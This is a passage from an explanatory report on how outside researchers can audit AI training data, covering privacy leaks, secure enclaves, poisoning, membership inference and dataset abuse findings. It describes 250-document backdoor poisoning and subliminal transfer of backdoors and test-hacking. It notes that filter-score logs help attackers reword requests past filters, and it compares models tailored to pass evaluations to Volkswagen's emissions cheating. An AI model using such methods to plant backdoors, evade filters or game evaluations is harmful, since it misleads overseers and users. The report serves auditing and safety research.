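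Software cannot control what researchers remember and repeat, so companies also use nondisclosure agreements. Casper and colleagues point to financial auditing, where contracts, formal training and independence rules backed by regulators discourage leaks. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several AI companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. But Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, so employees may be a greater risk than evaluators. A nondisclosure agreement can also restrict what a researcher publishes.

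### A search service over a private corpus

Suppose a developer lets researchers search its training data, and each search returns the number of matching documents and a few 30-word extracts. A researcher searches for "bleach and ammonia" and finds 3,200 documents. Most of the extracts are safety warnings, but one comes from a forum where people swap dangerous pranks. The researcher gets useful information about what the model learned, and the developer reveals very little to competitors.

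Ten thousand queries could reveal more about the training data. If the service can count matches by website, a program could go through a list of 5,000 sites and estimate how much of the data came from each. A rival would want those estimates. If common words had suspiciously few matches, the rival could also guess at the rules the company used to filter its data.

The extracts can also leak whole documents. If each extract starts at the words that matched, a program can repeatedly search for the last five words of one extract to get the next 25 words of the document, copying a 600-word article in 24 queries.

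Even document counts can reveal information about a person. Suppose 57 documents mention a clinic, and 56 mention the clinic but not Jane Smith. Then exactly one document mentions both. A rule against reporting counts below ten would not prevent this, because both counts are above ten.

Differential privacy adds random noise to answers so that no single document noticeably affects them. Adding or removing one document changes a count by at most one, so the service can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak) with scale 1/ε. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 14. The count of 3,200 documents might then be returned as 3,188, which is just as useful to the researcher, but the noise would hide the difference between 57 and 56.

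But someone who asks the same question repeatedly can average the noise away. After 10,000 independent answers, the standard deviation of the average is only 0.14, and Jane Smith's document is visible again. The service could store its first answer and repeat it, but a user could get around this by rewording the query. A stronger rule sets a total privacy budget, of which k queries use up kε, and the service stops answering when the budget runs out. Researchers who might share what they learn would need a joint budget, and the first few could use it up.

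Noise cannot protect the extracts, because randomly changed text is no longer an extract. It also does little to hide how much data came from each website, since large counts stay nearly accurate. The service would have to limit how much of any document it shows and have someone check the queries for suspicious patterns. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, recommend both differential privacy and query review to stop rivals from reconstructing a model. In this example, query review would protect the company's trade secrets better than differential privacy would, but it would protect Jane Smith less.

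### Personal data

Text from the web contains a great deal of personal information, and some developers also hold private data. Bucknall and colleagues mention Meta's access to what people post on Facebook and Instagram. A company that shared such data with researchers could breach the EU's data protection law, even if it had no commercial reason to withhold the data.

The same problem is more serious with filter logs, because they record what users asked. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that people use chatbots in private, may tell them personal things and expect the conversation to stay private. They suggest strict privacy controls and perhaps a vetting scheme for researchers who want usage data. The privacy objection is weak when researchers want only the log entries for their own test requests.

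When someone has to read documents to judge them, a company can offer an on-site reading room. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries routinely use: screening and escorting visitors, giving them accounts that expire automatically, and logging every file they open. Visitors cannot easily take copies away, but they still see any personal data in the documents. The company would therefore need a legal basis for showing them that data, and might have to remove names first.

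### Copyright claims

Developers fear that an audit will uncover real copyright infringement, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that some companies keep their datasets private partly to protect themselves from copyright claims. By August 2024, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all faced legal challenges over how they had obtained training data. Harrington and Vermeulen add that illegal material in a dataset could bring criminal liability. A nondisclosure agreement with a researcher offers limited protection, since a court can order a company to let the other side in a lawsuit inspect its data.

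A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without showing the data. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) designed a protocol, ZKAudit, that uses these proofs. Their first example is a copyright owner who wants to know whether a company trained a model on the owner's work.

The company first publishes separate cryptographic commitments to its dataset and its weights. A commitment hides the contents but prevents the company from changing them later. The company also publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights. Without that proof, it could commit to a cleaned-up dataset that it never used. The copyright owner can then ask how many documents contain a certain passage. The company computes the answer in private and publishes it with a proof that it came from the committed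 data.

ZKAudit keeps the training data and weights secret but reveals the model's architecture. It doesn't address a company's fear of a copyright suit, because it would give the other side a reliable answer about whether the training data included copyrighted work. It would be more useful to a company that wanted to show, for example, that its training data did not contain the questions in a safety test.

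The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to prove that the training took place as claimed. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) found that even the most efficient general-purpose proof systems could not handle a computation as large as training without significant optimisation. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes proofs of training as prototypes.

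*zkLLMPoT* (2026), from researchers at Peking University, avoids the problem by proving something about the finished model instead. The company commits to the model's weights, an auditor chooses some test texts, and the company proves how well the model predicts them. For the operations the researchers measured, making the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. The proof is therefore practical, but it can't be used to check what was in the training data.

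### Stolen weights

The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and anyone who steals the weights gets the model for free. After Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the full model, including its weights, leaked onto BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection.

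Shallower access can also leak information about a model. Researchers have worked out details of a model's internal size from the token probabilities that an API returned. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have collected answers through large numbers of automated queries and trained its own models on them, a technique called distillation. That requires only an API account, so refusing white-box access would not have prevented it.

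Researchers can use a model's weights without taking them away, because the developer can run white-box tests on its own servers and return the results through an API. Casper and colleagues also propose bringing auditors to the developer's offices, where they could work more flexibly than through an API and with less risk of a leak. Their case for on-site access rests on experience in other industries, and they compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. They are less sure that companies could make visiting auditors follow security rules as reliably as employees do, unless the law helped.

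### Keeping the test secret from the company

When researchers work on the developer's servers or in its offices, the developer can watch them. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for safe access have protected the company's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which each side needs information the other wants to keep private. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R<sub>M</sub> what the owner needs from the evaluator. Let P<sub>E</sub> be what the evaluator wants to keep private and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs from the owner. The problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> are both non-empty.

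An evaluator mainly wants to hide the test questions and the scoring method, so that the company cannot tailor its model to them or train on them by accident. Bucknall and colleagues compare such tailoring to Volkswagen's cars, which recognised official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. A company that hosts an AI evaluation would not need software to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place. Some companies offer not to keep customers' queries, but an outside evaluator may have no way to check whether they do.

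Keeping evaluators' methods secret from a company can limit what the evaluators find. After ARC (now METR) tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company could give evaluators most of that help by telling them more about the model. The evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the company already knew, but they would stay independent.

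A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides, and *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how one works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into a chip, which uses them to produce signatures that nobody can forge. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip then signs a digital fingerprint of all the software in the enclave.

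The developer and the evaluator each check that fingerprint against the one they expect. If it matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test. Each can hide parts of its own code from the other, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Once both approve the code, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

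In 2024, OpenMined tested an early version of an enclave with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The test used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. Beers and Toner wrote in early 2025 that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Their claim was premature because the only enclave trial with an AI company had used GPT-2.

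Both sides in the 2026 pilot had real secrets. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, supplied questions that no model had ever processed, taken from a private safety benchmark on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

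The protection depended partly on trusting Google. An enclave is safe as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company being tested. A Google service verified the chip's signature, and some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect everything. AVERI knew about these limits and went ahead. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation.

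Flash Lite, which Trask and colleagues call "frontier-class", is a small model that ran on a single chip, while the largest models need many chips working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that trusted results from one chip may give an auditor too little information about a system spread over many. The pilot also gave the evaluators only black-box access. It showed that a company's model can be tested without the company reading the test, but not yet that an enclave can support white-box research on a leading model.

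### Misuse and staff time

Someone could use a model without its usual refusals to do harm. Charnock and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who uses one to plan a cyberattack. Disclosing details of the filters is also risky. If a log shows that a filter blocked a request with a score of 0.81 and a threshold of 0.80, an attacker who sees it knows that slightly milder wording will probably get through. A log that named the filter but omitted the score and threshold would reveal much less.

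Companies deal with the risk of misuse mostly by choosing whom to trust, and they have already done this with frontier models. For example, SecureBio tested Astra without its usual refusals, and in February 2026 OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers before letting them use more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues also suggest limiting how long testers have access, keeping fine-tuned copies in an isolated environment, and agreeing in advance how to report a dangerous discovery. The risk of misuse is a good argument against giving everyone an unfiltered model, but a much weaker one against giving it to a known laboratory under contract.

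Every arrangement of this kind requires company staff to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise, and a long evaluation may delay a release. The safeguards add to the work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to coordinate with evaluators, and that the field agree on standard terms to shorten negotiations. In the enclave trials, the 2024 test ran in under two hours once everything was in place, but Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Limited staff time could justify working with fewer evaluators, but it hardly justifies refusing all of them.

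### The RUSI threat list and matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. They consulted 39 experts, including AI company staff, evaluators and security specialists, and drew up a list of seven risks that come with outside access:

- model theft: copying a working model, by taking the weights or by distillation
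- capability reconstruction: learning enough about the training process to build a similar model
- model manipulation: changing the model itself, for instance by poisoning its data
- jailbreak or safety bypass: getting around the safeguards without changing the model
- accidental exposure: leaking something by mistake
- credential compromise: using an evaluator's stolen login
- access persistence: keeping access after it should have ended

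The paper adds weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. High means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, medium means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low means it helps only indirectly. A dash means the paper gives no rating.

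| Access to | Theft | Recon-struction | Manip-ulation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Model internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Model internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
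| Configuration, such as system prompts | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools, connections and filters | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

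The matrix supports companies' caution about training data, which rates high for both reconstruction and accidental exposure. Ordinary queries also rate high for jailbreaks, but every paying customer can send them, so that rating is no reason to refuse a researcher. The matrix gives little guidance on filter logs because filters share a row with software tools and network connections, and the high rating in that row concerns backdoors in connected tools.

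The ratings are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of the real examples, such as the criminal who used Claude to develop ransomware, did not involve evaluators. The ratings describe how useful a kind of access would be to an attacker, not how often evaluators leak anything or whether they do so more than employees. The paper does not treat a high rating as grounds for refusing access. The first recommendation on RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* page is that security concerns should not impede evaluations critical to safety.

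## What a search of training data can find

Researchers who searched large public training datasets have found material that the datasets' creators had missed or underestimated. These findings give some idea of what outsiders miss when a company keeps its data closed. The two image datasets discussed here both come from Common Crawl, the one public dataset that OpenAI names among its sources for Astra.

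### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, each with a short text that accompanied the image. The nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and developers trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, on parts of it. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory received a tip about the dataset in September 2023 from another researcher, who had seen keywords in some image descriptions and suspected that it contained child sexual abuse material.

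*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) relied mainly on hash-matching, because nobody can look through five billion pictures and child abuse images are illegal to possess. In hash-matching, a computer compares the fingerprints of all the files in a dataset with lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, which child-protection organisations keep. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint that changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar-looking pictures similar fingerprints, so it can recognise a resized image.

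Neither kind of hash can detect an image that is not on the lists. To look for unlisted images, Thiel added classifiers and nearest-neighbour queries, which retrieve the images most similar to a given one. The researchers did not view the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to a US child-protection centre, and its Canadian counterpart confirmed them where it could.

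404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected images and that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION's own filters had missed these images before it released the dataset. Thiel could check the dataset without LAION's permission because anyone could download the list.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. LAION (2024) then checked its links against 16.2 million fingerprints from two child-protection organisations, plus a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Thiel's list of 3,114 fingerprints produced 1,714 matches, while the 16.2 million produced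 1,147 (some links matched more than one list). Thiel's list presumably produced more matches because he had compiled it from this dataset.

LAION called 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead, but it is one only for exact copies of images already on the lists. LAION matched exact fingerprints, which would miss a known image that someone had resized, and no list includes images that nobody has reported yet. The figure therefore does not refute claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links, although LAION said it did.

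Stanford wanted people who had built datasets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and it wanted websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, according to another Fortune (2023) article. By September 2024, the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Thiel wrote in the report that the images probably had some influence on models, but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can also combine things it learned from lawful pictures.

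### Personal documents in CommonPool

No list of fingerprints exists for strangers' CVs, so researchers have to find them by recognising the type of document. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, did this for DataComp CommonPool, a follow-up to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion captioned images. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million entries. They used software to extract any text from the images, then flagged likely cases with keyword searches and a detector for personal information. The detector misidentified random strings of digits as account numbers, so the researchers checked the flagged images by hand.

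The researchers searched a thousandth of the dataset using keywords for CVs and cover letters. The search flagged 3,770 images, of which 3,634 were still downloadable. Removing illegible documents and obvious fakes left 805. The researchers then looked for each person online and kept a document only if it shared at least three details, such as a job title or university, with a public profile or news story. That left 168, which suggests about 168,000 in the full dataset, with a margin of error from 136,000 to 200,000. They used the lower end as their headline figure. The total may be well above even that, because keywords miss some CVs and many real people have no public profile.

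The sample also contained credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates. CommonPool's creators had used software to find and blur faces, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it had missed at least 100 million images of faces. An outsider who read only that the dataset came with face blurring would not have known this.

By April 2025, 21% of the sampled links no longer worked. Anyone who searches a public list of links sees what is on the web now, which may differ from what a model trained on two years earlier. A developer that kept its own copy would not have this problem, so if outsiders could access that copy, closed data could be easier to audit than open data in this respect.

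### What a random sample misses

Sampling worked for CVs because there were so many of them, but it would have worked badly for the images Thiel found. A 0.1% sample of LAION-5B would contain one of the 1,008 confirmed images on average, with a 36% chance of containing none.

A small number of documents can change how a model behaves. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 planted documents could give a language model a backdoor that responds to a certain trigger. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, so affecting a larger model would take far more documents. But 250 worked about equally well on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the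 largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean data. Those models are much smaller than the leading ones, and the main experiment tested a simple behaviour, so the same number may not hold for every model and behaviour.

Suppose 250 such documents lie among one billion, and an auditor examines a random million. Each planted document has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the sample. The chance that at least one is there is

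1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>250</sup> ≈ 22%.

An auditor who reads a million documents and finds nothing has learned very little. The sample would need about 12 million documents to have a 95% chance of including at least one that the auditor is looking for. Reading them at a minute each would take roughly a hundred working years, and the auditor would still have to recognise the document when it came up.

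A search can cover all one billion documents, but the auditor has to know what to search for. If the auditor knows the trigger phrase, one query returns all 250 planted documents. Otherwise, the auditor might run a classifier that flags suspicious text. Even if the classifier caught every planted document and wrongly flagged only one harmless document in 10,000, it would return about 100,000 false alarms, or 400 for each real case. An auditor could also start from something odd in the model's answers and search for related words, as teams did in one auditing game.

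### Searching a whole text corpus

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents two tools for searching entire collections and applies them to ten, totalling more than 35 terabytes. One tool goes through every document and counts items such as email addresses or exact duplicates. The other uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book.

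About half the documents in RedPajama, a public imitation of the data behind Meta's LLaMA, were duplicates. The largest collection, the English web corpus mC4-en, contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. The researchers checked 100 random matches of each kind by hand and found that 92% of the email addresses were real, but only 66% of the phone numbers. In LAION's English captions, only 7% of the phone numbers were real. Counts alone could therefore badly mislead an auditor who cannot see the text.

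They also searched four of the collections for questions from 82 tests, to check for the kind of exposure that OpenAI suspected with Astra and ExploitBench. Fifteen of the tests had at least 5% of their questions in one of the collections, while the other 67 fell below that level in all four. RedPajama contained more than half the questions of eight tests, and every question of COPA, a test of reasoning about cause and effect. Anyone with the data can easily run this check.

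A suffix array is a faster way to search for exact phrases. It lists every position in a text where a word begins, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so every place where the text continues "bleach and ammonia" falls in one block. A computer finds the block by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. The length of the block gives the number of matches, and each entry points back to a document.

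### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so it can show users where the wording of an answer also appears in that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that does this. The tool searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) that one of these models trained on, including the post-training examples.

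OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the data. It needs only one lookup for each starting point because, if the full wording is absent, the closest match is next to where that wording would have been in the sorted list. The tool then keeps the stretches least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their words are. It keeps 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the researchers' trial. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by how closely their words match those of the question and answer. The search took about 4.5 seconds per answer in the trial.

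In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found web pages with the same words. In another, a model solved a competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one step of its calculation in the post-training data. But many matches are only loosely relevant. The researchers had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3, and the top-ranked document for each answer averaged 1.82.

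Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer. Suppose a model writes "never mix bleach and ammonia" and the tool shows ten pages with that phrase. The model may have learned the warning from thousands of other pages, some worded differently. If the developer removed those ten pages and retrained the model, it would probably write the same thing. Retraining is the direct way to test for a cause, but it costs far too much to do for every answer.

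Other methods try to estimate what retraining would show without doing it. One is *TRAK* (2023), which was tested partly on fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. In this test, researchers train a pretrained model further on a set of abstracts and pick out the facts it gets right only afterwards. Something in the abstracts must have taught the model those facts. But the benchmark scores a method on whether it retrieves abstracts that express the same fact, which doesn't prove that a particular abstract was responsible. Influence functions, an older approach, use gradients to find the examples that most affected an answer. Liu and colleagues consider them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens, and using them requires the model as well as the data.

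A match can still be useful because it shows that the model could have copied the wording and lets the auditor read the matching page. It may also reveal that a seemingly original sentence is not original.

### Rewording, translation and synthetic text

Exact-phrase search fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with some names changed, such as those of variables. Renaming does not change what the code does, but each new name interrupts the match. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure that rewards ranking the true source near the top. These experiments were preliminary and used code, so results for ordinary prose may differ,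 but a paraphrase interrupts matches in much the same way.

An exact search for "bleach and ammonia" will not find a Spanish page about "lejía y amoniaco". Hong and colleagues checked mainly English text, and all ten collections in *What's In My Big Data?* were in English, so these findings are much weaker evidence about other languages. Search by meaning can find passages that an exact search misses, because it turns each passage into a list of numbers and looks for passages with similar lists. But its results are approximate, so unlike an exact index, it cannot establish that a phrase is absent from the data.

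Text written by other models is harder to trace to its origins. OpenAI trained Astra partly on text that its earlier models had generated. An auditor who searched that text could see what Astra learned from, but not what had led the earlier models to write it. If one of them had picked up a false claim from a web page, the auditor could not trace the claim to that page without also searching the earlier model's data.

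### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a problem, which they called subliminal learning, that a person would not have found even by reading all the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said a cat, even though its training examples had not mentioned one.

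A search for "cat" in those examples would return nothing. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that two more serious traits, a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a test environment, could pass from teacher to student in the same way, though transfer depended heavily on the precise set-up.

Another limit is that transfer normally requires the teacher and student to have started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained models on numbers generated by a different family of models and found no transfer. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. A shared base model is not unusual inside a company that uses its own models to generate training data.

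*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. If that is right, the risk may be smaller when a company trains all of a model's weights. The original experiments worked reliably on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI gives no details of how its fine-tuning service works, so the paper studied open models instead. This lack of access made it harder to explain a finding about the limits of searching data.

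The trait leaves a trace in the numbers, but a reader would not notice it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research that found the signal in a small set of tokens, at points where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. When researchers left those tokens out of training, most of the effect disappeared. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reviews attempts to detect such data, including one that picks out the affected parts of an otherwise harmless dataset. These methods are new and generally need a model to analyse the data, so a search box would not be enough.

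An auditor with the student's weights may not need the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* identifies the trait from the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights, without looking at the training examples. As a simpler precaution, the developer could record which model generated each batch of data. The auditor could use this record to find out which teacher to test, although the record would not reveal the trait.

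## What outsiders can learn about training data they cannot search

Researchers who study a closed model cannot search its training data, as Thiel, Hong and OLMoTrace could with the data they studied. They have to rely on the model's behaviour, what the company publishes and, if they are suing the company, what a judge orders it to show.

### Testing whether a model has seen a document

Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on. Membership inference uses this to estimate whether a given document was in the training data. The tester feeds the document to the model and records the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For a document of n tokens, the loss is

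L = −(1/n) Σ log p(x<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>1</sub> … x<sub>i−1</sub>),

which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict. The simplest test flags any document whose loss is below a threshold.

Some text is easy for any model to predict, such as a label that repeats "keep out of reach of children" in every paragraph. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several corrections for this. One divides the model's loss, or prediction error, by the text's compressed size, so that text doesn't look familiar just because it is repetitive. Another subtracts the loss of a second model on the same text. A third looks only at the least likely tokens, where a model that hasn't seen the text before should do worst.

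These tests need grey-box access because the tester must have the probability of every token in the document. An API that gives probabilities for only the five most likely tokens will often leave out the token that appears in the document, and a chatbot app gives no probabilities.

Testers usually report results as an AUROC, the chance that a test ranks a random member (a document from the training data) above a random non-member. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Duan and colleagues ran five tests on models with public training data and up to 12 billion weights. No test scored above 0.6 on six of the seven kinds of text. On the seventh, computer code, the best score was about 0.7.

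"Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?" gives two main reasons why it is hard to tell whether a model trained on a particular passage. A large model usually trains on each passage about once, among billions of others, so a single passage leaves little trace. Text held out of training also overlaps with the training data, because people quote and copy each other. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia text also appeared in the training data, as did 76.9% of those in held-out code.

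Duan and colleagues also changed a few words in documents that had been in the training data. The tests classified the altered versions as absent, often more confidently than documents that really were absent. So an outsider could get the wrong answer just because their copy of a page differs slightly from the one the developer collected.

Earlier studies of membership inference reported scores of around 0.8, but some compared Wikipedia pages from before 2017 with pages from after 2023, which a test can tell apart by the events they mention. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) shows how much such differences can contribute to a score. Its best test scored 0.85 on GitHub code, but a "blind" baseline, which doesn't use the model, scored 0.79.

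In stronger tests, the tester trains many reference models, some with the document and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights to measure how well this works. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUROC stayed below 0.7. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 documents flagged most strongly were in the training data. Half of all the candidates were in the training data, so picking 1,000 at random would have found about 500.

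The test's result for a single document could also change when the researchers retrained the model with the data in a different order. No outsider could run this test on a leading closed model, because it would require training dozens of comparable models.

The most careful comparison so far, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026), ran 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion weights, covering both pretraining and post-training data. The best tests had an average score of 0.68 and did considerably better on curated maths problems than on other text. Larger models were easier to test up to 13 billion weights, but models with 32 billion were no easier than those with 13 billion. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, some scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless test look excellent.

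To make a fair comparison, Shi and colleagues needed documents that were certainly absent from each model's training data. They indexed all of that data and rejected any candidate document if at least a fifth of its 13-token sequences appeared there. They needed full access to the training data to measure how well this substitute for searching it works.

### Why nobody knows the false-alarm rate

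Someone who claims that a company trained a model on a document has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave as it does if the company had left the document out. The direct way to test this is to retrain the model several times without the document, which an outsider can't do. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that such attacks cannot provide this proof for closed models.

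Testers have tried three ways around this, and Zhang and colleagues reject them all:

- Measure false alarms on documents written after the model's training ended. These differ from older documents in subject and wording, so the rate may not carry over.
- Adjust such a set until it resembles the older documents. This reduces the mismatch, but leaves a weak test that applies to few documents.
- Compare a published article with an unpublished draft of it. Other sites may have quoted or discussed the published version, so the model could find it more familiar without having trained on the article itself.

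The last objection seems less serious for safety research than for a copyright claim. A researcher who wants to know whether a model learned from a dangerous text may not care whether the developer collected the original or a long quotation. Rezaei and Liu (2022) reached a similar conclusion about earlier models in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They thought the tests could identify a group of similar items that a model had memorised. But they found that the tests often flagged items that closely resembled the training data without being in it, and warned that a company could use this to discredit an auditor in court.

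Data owners can get stronger evidence if they prepare before publishing. Suppose a publisher adds a random nine-digit number to each article. After a model comes out, the publisher compares the model's loss on an article's real number with its loss on 999 other random numbers. If the real number has the lowest loss, the publisher concludes that the model trained on the article. If the model never trained on it, the real number is no more likely to rank first than any other, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, if the publisher ranks N numbers, including the real one, and counts any rank up to k as a detection, the false-alarm rate is at most k/N.

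Outsiders can test whether a model was trained on text they marked with numbers, without knowing anything else about the training data. Researchers who write a safety test could mark their questions this way, provided the developer's filters don't strip the numbers out and the API returns the necessary probabilities. The method can't be used on the millions of pages that nobody marked.

Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, propose a method that can be added to existing tests. They say it guarantees a limit on the expected share of flagged documents that were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues' objection would still apply wherever a tester had to calibrate the method on documents that nobody could confirm were absent from that data.

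### When most flags are wrong

Even when a test's false-alarm rate is known, most of its flags can be wrong if few of the candidates are members. Suppose a test catches 5% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. An auditor runs it on 100,000 web pages about household chemicals, of which 1 in 1,000 was in the training data. The test catches 5 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 non-members, so about 0.5% of its flags are correct.

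Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, give the general formula. If p is the share of candidates that are members, TPR the share of members caught and FPR the share of non-members flagged, the chance that a flag is right is

p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

The same test looks very different as p changes:

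| Members among 100,000 candidates | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 500 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 900 | 36% |
| 100 | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |

Researchers often evaluate tests on equal numbers of members and non-members, as in the first row. An auditor usually doesn't know which row applies, because p depends on the hidden data.

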